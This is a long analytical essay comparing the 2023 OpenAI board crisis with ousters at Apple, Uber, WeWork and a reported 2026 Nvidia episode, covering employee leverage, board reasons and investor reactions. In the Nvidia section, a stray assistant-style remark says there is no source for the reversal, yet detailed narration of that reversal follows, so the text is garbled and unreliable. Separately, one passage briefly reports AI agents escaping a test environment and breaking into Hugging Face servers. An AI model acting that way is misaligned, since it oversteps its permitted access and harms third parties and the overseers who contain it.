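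### Loyalty, money and pressure

Some employees admitted to mixed motives within weeks. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one who told Business Insider that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". The technology site Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, adds that some people felt pressured to sign.

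These comments come from a few anonymous people at a company with a staff of 770, and the person who spoke of a bluff no longer worked there. It is also unclear what the bluff was. Many employees evidently didn't want to work for Microsoft, but they might still have left OpenAI for somewhere else.

There is good evidence that others were sincere. The newsletter SemiAnalysis described Saturday as "the night of a hundred hearts", when most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman. Microsoft did not announce its offer until the following night. But money may still have influenced these employees, because the press was already reporting on Saturday that the share sale was in danger. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leading researchers, are more convincing examples because they resigned on Friday, before anyone had promised to replace what they might lose.

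InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the employees accusing the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company". These complaints about the board's conduct appear to support the ordinary-ouster reading, in which staff would have accepted a dismissal that the board handled well. But employees worried about their shares would have had every reason to write the same letter, since mentioning a share sale would not persuade a nonprofit's directors.

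Probably, loyalty produced the first few hundred signatures, and money and pressure produced most of the rest. If so, a better explanation from the board might have reduced the number of early signers enough to keep many others from following. It would have done less to persuade employees who wanted the tender offer to go through.

### What the staff did at Apple and Uber

Five Apple employees left with Jobs to start NeXT, his new computer company. Apple sued Jobs within days, accusing him of exploiting confidential information, and they settled in early 1986. The Hermiston Herald's *Comparing the sudden firings of Sam Altman and Steve Jobs* (2023) identifies the staff's reaction as a key difference from OpenAI, noting that Apple "plugged along for more than a decade" without Jobs.

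Apple's employees were in a much weaker position. The company had laid off about 1,200 people that June, roughly a fifth of its workforce, so those who remained had reason to fear being laid off too. Jobs could not have hired thousands of them, and they could not have taken the Macintosh with them because Apple owned the designs, the factories and the dealer contracts. The lawsuit was a warning to anyone else thinking of joining him. OpenAI's researchers would have had much less to fear from such a suit, since Microsoft already had a licence to the technology they would be working on.

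Uber's employees came closer to a revolt. After Kalanick resigned in June 2017, more than 1,000 of the company's 12,000 to 14,000 employees, or about 7% to 8%, signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in an operating role.

| | Apple, 1985 | Uber, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What employees did | 5 left with Jobs | More than 1,000 signed a petition | 747 signed a letter threatening to leave |
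| Share of the staff | About 0.1% | 7–8% | 97% |
| Jobs on offer elsewhere | A few at NeXT | No offer to the whole group | Places for everyone at Microsoft |
| Result | Jobs stayed out | Kalanick stayed out | Altman returned |

The Uber petition failed for several reasons. The signers asked for Kalanick's return but did not threaten to leave together, and no company had offered to hire them all. Many of their colleagues blamed him for the scandals of that year. The investors who had forced him out controlled much of the vote and thought the company would be worth more without him. Uber employees with shares might well have agreed. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman's dismissal threatened the value of employees' shares.

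### Departures that changed little at the top

Researchers with scarce skills can leave a lab without affecting who runs it. Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. On 14 January 2026 she announced that Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was leaving. The same day, OpenAI said it had rehired Zoph, along with Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz.

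Murati named a new chief technology officer at once and was still chief executive that May, when she gave the testimony that *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes. The departures were a serious loss for a young company, but those who left made no collective public demand about its leadership, and most of their colleagues stayed.

Safety researchers at OpenAI had even less influence when they left in 2024, and their departures did not put Altman's job in danger. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned that May. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had to reassure the public about safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that by August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former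 OpenAI researcher, was describing a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AI's risks.

Leaving as a critic could also be expensive, because OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take back the equity of former employees who spoke badly of the company. Altman apologised for the terms and said he had not known about them, but Gizmodo relayed a Vox report that he and other executives had signed the relevant documents. Microsoft had promised in 2023 to replace what Altman's supporters would lose, but nobody made a comparable promise to his critics.

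### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

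Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further details.

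Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting work and had asked for it to be removed, but that IT staff never finished removing it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

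Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

The accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak and Wang both say that OpenAI gave them a reason connected with information. They dispute whether they did anything wrong and whether this was the real reason. OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle either question, so outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced a fair rule or used it against people it found inconvenient.

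Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand", but nobody is publicly known to have organised anything like the 2023 letter. In the example above, three departures hardly raise the chance that the company will collapse, so a colleague who cares about pay has no reason to follow them. OpenAI also acted before the three could gather support. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

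### Protection and restraint

So far, employees have done more to protect lab leaders than to restrain them. Employees can unite more easily behind a dismissed chief executive because they only have to agree on reversing one recent decision. Senior managers may help them organise, and another company that wants to hire the whole team may pay for the move. Employees who want a lab to spend more on safety have to agree on how much to spend and what to give up for it, and then challenge the people who set their pay.

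Still, leaders do sometimes give way. In 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs candidates who favour the AI industry. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Many OpenAI employees objected. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that Jason Kwon showed staff a preview of a company blog post on 1 June. In the post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it.

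Ten days after the company published it, Brockman told employees that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, adds that a group of employees said in July they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Brockman's decision not to give more was a success for the staff, but a fairly easy concession for him, because it saved him $25 million and his job was never at stake.

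Sutskever and Murati also helped start the 2023 attempt to remove Altman, but most of the staff knew nothing about their complaints. Senior employees can therefore get a chief executive removed if the board listens, but they need the rest of the staff to accept it. None of these cases shows what would happen if most of a lab's researchers openly wanted their chief executive gone. They could leave together, as OpenAI's staff could in 2023, and a board would find it very hard to resist them.

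### If AI does more of the research

Employees could lose some of this power as AI systems take over more of a lab's research. Suppose that in 2023, losing half the staff would have given a lab a 50% chance of collapse, but that the chance falls to 20% once AI agents can continue most of the work. The employee in the example, who leaves when the chance exceeds 25%, would then stay, and the cascade would stop before it reached the people who sign mainly for money.

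People who leave a lab also lose access to its AI systems. A researcher who relies on thousands of agents would need an employer with comparable models and computing power, and only a few companies have them. Microsoft's licence would have solved most of this problem for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

A small group of employees could instead gain power. If a few dozen people decide which experiments the agents run, each becomes harder to replace, and they can agree on a demand more easily than 770 people can. Power might then pass from the staff as a whole to its most senior researchers, who have the closest ties to the chief executive. A board would have less reason to fear a mass walkout but would still need that group's support. Safety researchers outside the group would probably have even less influence than the three whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

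## The reasons boards give

A board that depends on its staff has to give them a reason for dismissing the chief executive. What OpenAI's directors said in November 2023 doesn't fit the common claim that AI labs remove leaders over the mission, whereas older technology companies removed them over money, even though that claim is based almost entirely on OpenAI.

### Performance, conduct and mission

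A performance reason concerns results, such as sales, profits or the company's value. A conduct reason concerns the chief executive's behaviour, such as misleading the board or doing private business with the company. A mission reason is that the chief executive is leading the company away from its purpose, even if the company is making plenty of money.

By these definitions, the complaints against Jobs were mostly about performance, those against Kalanick mostly about conduct, and those against Neumann about both.

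| Case | Performance | Conduct | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Macintosh sales and Apple's profits fell | Jobs tried to have Sculley removed | None |
| Uber, 2017 | A minor part of the complaint | A series of scandals | None |
| WeWork, 2019 | Heavy losses and a postponed flotation | Neumann's private dealings with the company | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None, as ChatGPT was a huge success | The board said Altman was not candid | The board said this hindered its work |

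The reasons people gave may differ from their motives. Hamdani and Kastiel noted that concerns about misconduct at Uber began three years before investors seriously questioned Kalanick's leadership. The investors may have cared about his conduct only once it threatened the value of their shares. The common claim is therefore partly right about the older companies, but it overlooks how often their boards and investors complained about behaviour.

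### Why candour mattered to this board

The board gave its reason for dismissing Altman in a single sentence. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".

This charge concerns conduct, and an ordinary company's board could make it too. OpenAI's board mentioned the mission in its announcement and said new leadership was necessary, but it didn't accuse Altman of abandoning the mission or releasing anything dangerous. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Robison (2023) reported.

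Still, the charge had a connection with the mission. Apple's directors could compare Jobs's forecasts with the number of Macintoshes that Apple sold. Outside directors at an AI lab can't test a model themselves, so they depend on what the management tells them about its safety. Suppose the chief executive assures them that a new model has no serious safety problem:

chance of a problem despite the assurance = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

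Here p is the chance of a problem as the directors judged it beforehand, and d is the chance that the chief executive would disclose a problem if one existed. The formula assumes that the chief executive never invents problems. If p is 20% and d is 95%, the chief executive's assurance lowers the chance of a problem to about 1%. If d is 50%, the chance falls only to 11%. If d is zero, it stays at 20%.

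A board can have a mission-related reason to dismiss a dishonest chief executive without believing that any particular model is dangerous. McCauley made roughly this argument in her deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said that OpenAI's structure only worked if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AI, according to Reuters.

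The argument can justify too much, because a board could describe almost any quarrel with its chief executive as an obstacle to oversight. It also applied less to Sutskever than to the other three directors. As chief scientist, he could see much of OpenAI's research for himself.

### The memo and the safety review

In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives, and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought the appropriate response was "termination". He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, which has not become public.

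Many of the examples that lawyers raised with Sutskever concern office politics. According to the memo, Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. The memo also criticised Altman for not giving a firm answer to Dario Amodei, who, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Such indecision is a management failing and has little to do with candour towards the board.

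One example bears more directly on safety. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. TechYes (2026) adds that Murati checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

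The memo describes what seems to be the same incident and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman told her something false, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI released a model without the proper review. It also doesn't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood the lawyers.

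David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, assumed that Altman had skipped the model's safety review and falsely said that nobody required one. He thought a board shouldn't tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. On that assumption he is probably right, since a chief executive who avoids a safety check once may do it again with a more dangerous model.

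Murati also described a wider problem with Altman's honesty. She said she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

### ChatGPT and the "pattern of behavior"

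OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling Toner or McCauley. GeekWire reports that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed", but thought the release showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting the mission. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* excerpts another report of Toner's testimony. In that version, Altman had not told her either, but she first heard of the release when an employee asked a different director whether the board knew about it.

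Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" based on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. His defence has some merit, because hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to matter so much. Customers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. When some employees bet on how many people would try the chatbot, the highest guess was 100,000, but it had 100 million users within two months.

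*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 forum post that reviews her claims one by one, points out that nobody has identified a rule or expectation that Altman broke. Without one, the launch is better evidence of weak procedures than of deceit. The directors could have required notice of every new product, and if they had not, that was partly their responsibility.

In the interview, Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said it had temporarily put the fund in his name to set it up as quickly as possible, and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024. Even if that explanation is true, he should have told the board, because directors need to know about possible conflicts to judge them.

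Toner's potentially most serious claim is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it impossible to tell how well they worked. If she is right, the board's complaint about his candour was also a complaint about safety. But she gave no details in the interview, and the trial evidence only partly fills that gap, since Murati described a false statement made to her, not to the board.

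In her testimony, Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" rather than any one of these incidents, and said there was "no one single cause", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. The pattern included resistance to oversight, manipulation of the board's processes, and complaints from two senior managers. McCauley similarly spoke of "buckets of concerns". Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for an individual case.

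A pattern can be convincing when single incidents are not, but only if the incidents are reasonably independent. Suppose a director hears of five incidents and thinks each has a 50% chance of an innocent explanation. If the incidents are unrelated, the chance that all five are innocent is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. But if the same colleague reported all five, and there is a 30% chance that this colleague misjudged the chief executive every time, the chance that all five are innocent is at least 30%.

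Despite its 52 pages, the memo was closer to the second situation, because most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. The memo claimed, for instance, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he never asked Kwon about the safety review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

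The three independent directors had evidence that didn't come through Murati. They knew what Altman had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave the board. The second incident is probably the best support for the charge as the board worded it, because it concerned a statement to directors that McCauley could contradict firsthand. The directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman, but those notes have not become public.

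### Altman's answer and Kevin Scott's

Altman denied the charge under oath. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and described his removal as an "incredible betrayal". In 2024 he had said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events. His denials are mostly general, which is understandable to the extent that his accusers were also vague. But misunderstanding explains a single incident better than it explains complaints from three directors and the chief technology officer.

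Kevin Scott of Microsoft gave a different explanation, which did not involve Altman's honesty. He emailed it to colleagues, including Microsoft's head of communications, on the Sunday after the dismissal. *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces the email in full. Scott thought Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over computing power and a promotion. OpenAI's researchers wanted more chips to train new models, and they resented the share that went to ChatGPT and other products. Altman had also promoted Pachocki, who had once worked for Sutskever, and put him in charge of the main research on new models. Scott wrote that Sutskever had a "very, very hard time" with this.

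In Scott's view, an employee of a normal company who loses such an argument accepts the decision or leaves. Sutskever was also a founder and a director, so he could take his complaint to the board. Scott thought the other directors were too inexperienced to see that firing Altman would make their problems worse. Scott also thought two of them were sympathetic because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risks of AI seriously.

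Apple had the same awkward arrangement in 1985, when Jobs sat on the board while working under the chief executive. Apple's other directors sided with the chief executive, whereas three of OpenAI's sided with the subordinate. Scott's account therefore fits well with the view that the OpenAI crisis was an ordinary ouster.

Part of Scott's account is plausible. The memo has a section on Pachocki and accuses Altman of pitting him against Sutskever, so the rivalry was evidently on Sutskever's mind. But Scott was writing while Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman, and he presented the email as Microsoft's "best understanding" of what had happened. The email doesn't address the board's charge. Resentment could explain why Sutskever wrote the memo, but the memo's contents could still be true, and his resentment can't explain why Murati, Toner and McCauley had their own complaints.

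The dispute over chips could also have been partly about the mission. A researcher who thinks OpenAI exists to develop AI safely may see giving chips to ChatGPT as a diversion. Scott thought the products paid for the research, which would have had far fewer chips without them. Both are arguments about what serves the mission, so a lab's quarrel over resources can be hard to tell from one over its purpose.

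### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. A special committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, supervised the review. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal. It concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". According to the firm, worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products did not cause the dismissal. Nor did the company's finances, the speed of its research, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The directors believed that removing Altman would reduce management problems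 and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

The firm criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting "a full inquiry" or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

Both sides can find support in these findings. The finding that the board's statement accurately recounted its reasons means that the directors really had lost trust in Altman, but not that they were right to. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is also weaker than it may appear, because a board can have good grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The summary doesn't address whether Altman misled the directors, which was the main point in dispute. It is also hard to see how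 the firm could consider the board's statement accurate, since the statement cited a "deliberative review process" and the board had not conducted a full inquiry.

OpenAI did not release the full report. Toner and McCauley complained about this in their May 2024 essay in The Economist, where they also accused Altman of creating a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers rejected their claims and pointed to the review. The forum post on Toner's interview notes that companies usually keep internal investigations private, and that her own board had also been criticized for explaining too little. But Altman had proposed both members of the committee as directors, which makes it harder to rely on a summary that outsiders can't check.

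Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers were answering a charge nobody had made. He argues that the old board had complained about candour and never claimed to be responding to an immediate safety problem. He is right about the board's statement. Lightcap had also told staff within days of the dismissal that it was caused by a "breakdown in communications", not by safety or security practices, according to an Axios report that Tsai (2023) quotes.

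There is therefore wide agreement that no dangerous product prompted the dismissal. The remaining disagreement is about whether a loss of trust counts as a safety concern when the directors' job is to oversee safety. The WilmerHale summary treats the two as separate, while McCauley and Toner saw them as connected. Their view is reasonable, but under it the mission explains why Altman's alleged conduct mattered and is not a separate ground for removing him.

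### Why a mission reason is hard to defend

The directors had a legal duty to protect the mission, so they might have been tempted to give that as their reason instead. That reason would have been harder to defend than the poor results Apple's directors could cite.

People can usually agree on whether sales fell, even if they disagree about why, but there is no agreed measure of whether OpenAI is benefiting humanity. In November 2023 its directors, executives and employees all appealed to that mission and drew opposite conclusions from it.

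A lab also has good reasons to keep some relevant facts secret. Details of a safety test might help competitors or people who want to misuse a model, and an account of an internal dispute can expose the employees who reported it. OpenAI's directors could hardly have published the memo's screenshots without revealing that many came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. But this explains only part of their silence, since they could have described the incident involving McCauley without revealing anything about OpenAI's technology.

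Shareholders can also show what a bad chief executive has cost them. WeWork's losses were stronger evidence against Neumann than any statement from the board could have been. The OpenAI nonprofit had no owners to suffer such a loss. If Altman's removal had prevented an accident years later, nobody would have known. The cost of removing him was obvious within a weekend, because employees could see that a sale of their shares was about to collapse.

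Sutskever recalled Toner replying to the executives that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, which shows how difficult the directors' position was. He testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

Toner's answer is defensible as a general principle. A nonprofit that exists to make AI safe should close its company rather than let it cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safer project in some circumstances. Sutskever also accepted the principle but disagreed about whether it applied to OpenAI that weekend.

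To claim that OpenAI's destruction might serve its mission, the directors needed a reason to think that the company would do more harm by surviving than by collapsing. They had accused Altman of not being candid with them, which might justify finding another chief executive, but they had not told the staff that OpenAI was about to do anything dangerous. Employees who heard the claim therefore had no reason to believe it.

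## Nvidia's reversal in November 2026

Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after eleven days. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, but it is a supplier to the labs, not a lab itself. Its shareholders elect the board in the ordinary way, and its directors had no mission to weigh against profit. If OpenAI's structure explains why its board had to take Altman back, Nvidia's board should have found it easier to keep Huang out.

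### The resignation

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and, as far as I know, has been its only chief executive. I don't have a source for a reversal at Nvidia in November 2026, so I haven't described one. If you share reporting on it, I can write the paragraph from that.

On Sunday 8 November, in NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologised to his staff for being unfaithful to his wife. The board opened an independent investigation the same day, but NVIDIA said the directors had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". On Tuesday the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to conduct the investigation.

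On Wednesday The New York Times, citing five people who had worked at Nvidia, reported a second relationship, with an executive who reported to Huang. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the board was preparing to push him out (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia future in limbo amid reported second affair*). The directors met that night to consider removing him, according to a Financial Times report cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). On Thursday Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately.

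The announcement gave no reason. Five days later Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after the disclosure of personal behaviour that did not meet the company's code of conduct. No director has said publicly that the board asked him to go, but he very probably resigned under pressure, since two newspapers had reported that the directors were preparing to remove him. Casiano (2026), in *Jensen Huang joins list of high-profile founders ousted from their own companies*, classed him with Jobs and Kalanick the same day.

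The board still had confidence in Huang after he admitted the affair on 8 November. The report about a subordinate was probably decisive. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said that report made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position". The directors may also have doubted his honesty. When they reinstated him, they said they were satisfied about his "candor", which would be odd to mention if they had never questioned it. They have not said what, if anything, he failed to tell them.

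Huang could not have outvoted the board's supporters. He owned about 3.61% of Nvidia and was its fourth-largest investor, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Each Nvidia share carries one vote, so he had less than a third of the voting power that Jobs had at Apple.

### The petition and the refusal

Nvidia's board had prepared better for a handover than OpenAI's. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and, unlike Murati, did not turn against the directors. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair. According to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return* (2026), the board also hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor.

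Huang's supporters started an online petition that passed 100,000 signatures within two days and 179,000 by 16 November, according to Lilly's *Call It A Comeback?* (2026). The signers included Elon Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips, and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games. Kumar's *1 Lakh Signatures For 'Bring Back CEO Jensen' Petition* (2026) reports that the organisers counted more than 53,000 shareholders among roughly the first 100,000 signers. They later counted more than 7,500 current employees, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026).

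These figures are weak evidence of pressure from inside the company, because signers described their own connection to Nvidia and nobody checked. The number of shareholders who signed also doesn't show how many votes they held. Nvidia employs tens of thousands of people, so 7,500 would be a minority of the staff even if every claim were true. The signers asked the board to bring Huang back during the inquiry, and reports of the letter mention no threat to resign. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted that some employees did not want him back. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, was therefore exaggerating when he wrote that "everyone in tech" thought the board had made a huge mistake.

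On the morning of 17 November, Huang wrote on X that he had made "serious mistakes in my personal life" and would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. That afternoon, Jones opened Nvidia's quarterly call with investors by saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He refused to take questions on the subject. Hanson reports in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that eight analysts spoke over the next 20 minutes or so and none asked about Huang by name. The closest question was about keeping talented staff.

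Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that day, up 103% from a year earlier. The quarter had ended on 25 October, while Huang was still in charge. Nvidia's directors, like OpenAI's, had parted with a chief executive whose company was doing extremely well.

### What investors thought Huang was worth

Nvidia's shares reached a record $239.24 in October. They had already lost about 20% since the scandal began when the first reports of the board's plans appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Board reportedly preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang*. They fell by more than 10% in early trading on 12 November and dropped sharply again the following week. On 23 November, moments after Nvidia announced Huang's return, they opened 33% higher at $165.57, as Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report. The previous closing price follows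 from these two figures:

previous close = $165.57 / 1.33 ≈ $124.50

The shares had lost about 48% since their October record, and Huang's return reversed a little over a third of that loss. The rest of the decline had other causes, probably including the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China and a wider fall in AI shares.

The rise of about $41 is roughly a quarter of the price with Huang back in charge. It may understate how much investors valued him, because some of them already expected him to return:

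price before = p × price with Huang + (1 − p) × price without him

Here p is the chance investors gave on the Friday that Huang would return. If p was 25%, a share without him was worth about $111, and his permanent absence would have cut the company's value by a third. But the rise could also overstate his value, because investors may have been relieved that the vacancy was over or expected friendlier treatment from a president who had campaigned for him.

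The superstar theory is somewhat circular when applied to Altman, so even a rough estimate of how much investors valued Huang helps it. They valued him very highly. Rasgon said, "Jensen is Nvidia, right?", and Bernstein had halved its target price from $400 to $200 on the morning of 12 November, before the resignation became public.

The board had a choice about Huang's return, although the analyst Dan Ives said afterwards that it "knew it had no choice". Kress was running the company, and Nvidia was in no danger of running out of money. But directors whose duty is to shareholders would have found a loss of this size very hard to ignore.

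### The president and the board

President Trump reportedly urged Huang to stay before the board accepted the resignation. The New York Times attributed this to two people briefed on the call, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026). Trump said publicly on 16 November that he "would not mind" a reinstatement. By Friday 20 November he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", and on Sunday 22 November he called on the board to act.

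That weekend Trump also called into a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to a single-source Semafor report that Mollman describes in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* that the directors voted on Sunday evening. Trump would not confirm the call but said, "Basically, I was represented at the board." CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that his officials had spent the weekend planning and had offered the company assurances.

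Trump and the board describe his influence differently. Trump said "I convinced" the directors (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*) and told CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". The board's announcement, published by NVIDIA, mentions only "input from senior levels of the United States government", which had made the directors confident that Huang posed no national security risk. It attributes the decision to the directors' meetings with Huang and to the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers.

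Trump and the board both had reasons to slant their accounts. Trump was claiming credit for a decision that had just set off a stock-market rally, and directors, who owe their duty to shareholders, would not want to admit to following a president's orders. But both said that the government gave the board an assurance about national security before the board acted. Trump added that the board had asked for one.

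The assurance was weak evidence. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but a person can be a security risk without breaking the law. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company where the businesswoman had been an executive, over possible breaches of export controls, and the board's own investigators had been working for less than two weeks.

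The government also had power over Nvidia's business because it decides which chips the company may sell to China. The reports describe Trump arguing and reassuring, not threatening, but directors of a company that needs export licences could hardly treat his call like one from an ordinary supporter.

It is unclear whether Trump changed the outcome. The board had accepted Huang's resignation even though Trump reportedly opposed it, and it refused to reinstate Huang the day after Trump first spoke publicly in favour of his return. In the five days before the board relented, the share price fell sharply, Trump personally lobbied the directors, and they got their assurance. The fall in the share price may also have contributed to Trump's lobbying. When a reporter asked him whether it had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

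He had grounds for concern about the wider market. Nvidia made up about 6% or 7% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index rose 5% on the day Huang returned, as Nolan reported, while Nvidia rose about 34%:

Nvidia's direct contribution = 6% to 7% × 34% ≈ 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points

More than half of the rise therefore came from other companies' shares. Few chief executives could affect a president's economic record so directly.

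### What the board kept

Huang returned under closer supervision than before. Jones stayed on as chair, and the board said the investigation would continue to its conclusion. The board also began looking for someone to fill the new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of directors.

The board also kept the committee for national security and export controls that it had created on 17 November. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and two other directors, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, are members. According to NVIDIA, its national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. If this works as planned, those teams can warn the directors about a problem without going through Huang.

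OpenAI's settlement also included an investigation, but three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. Nvidia announced no departures from its board, and Huang became a director again at once, whereas Altman waited almost four months. If Nvidia's directors use the powers they kept, the eleven days may have a lasting effect on how Huang runs the company, but the board has already shown that it will take him back under pressure.

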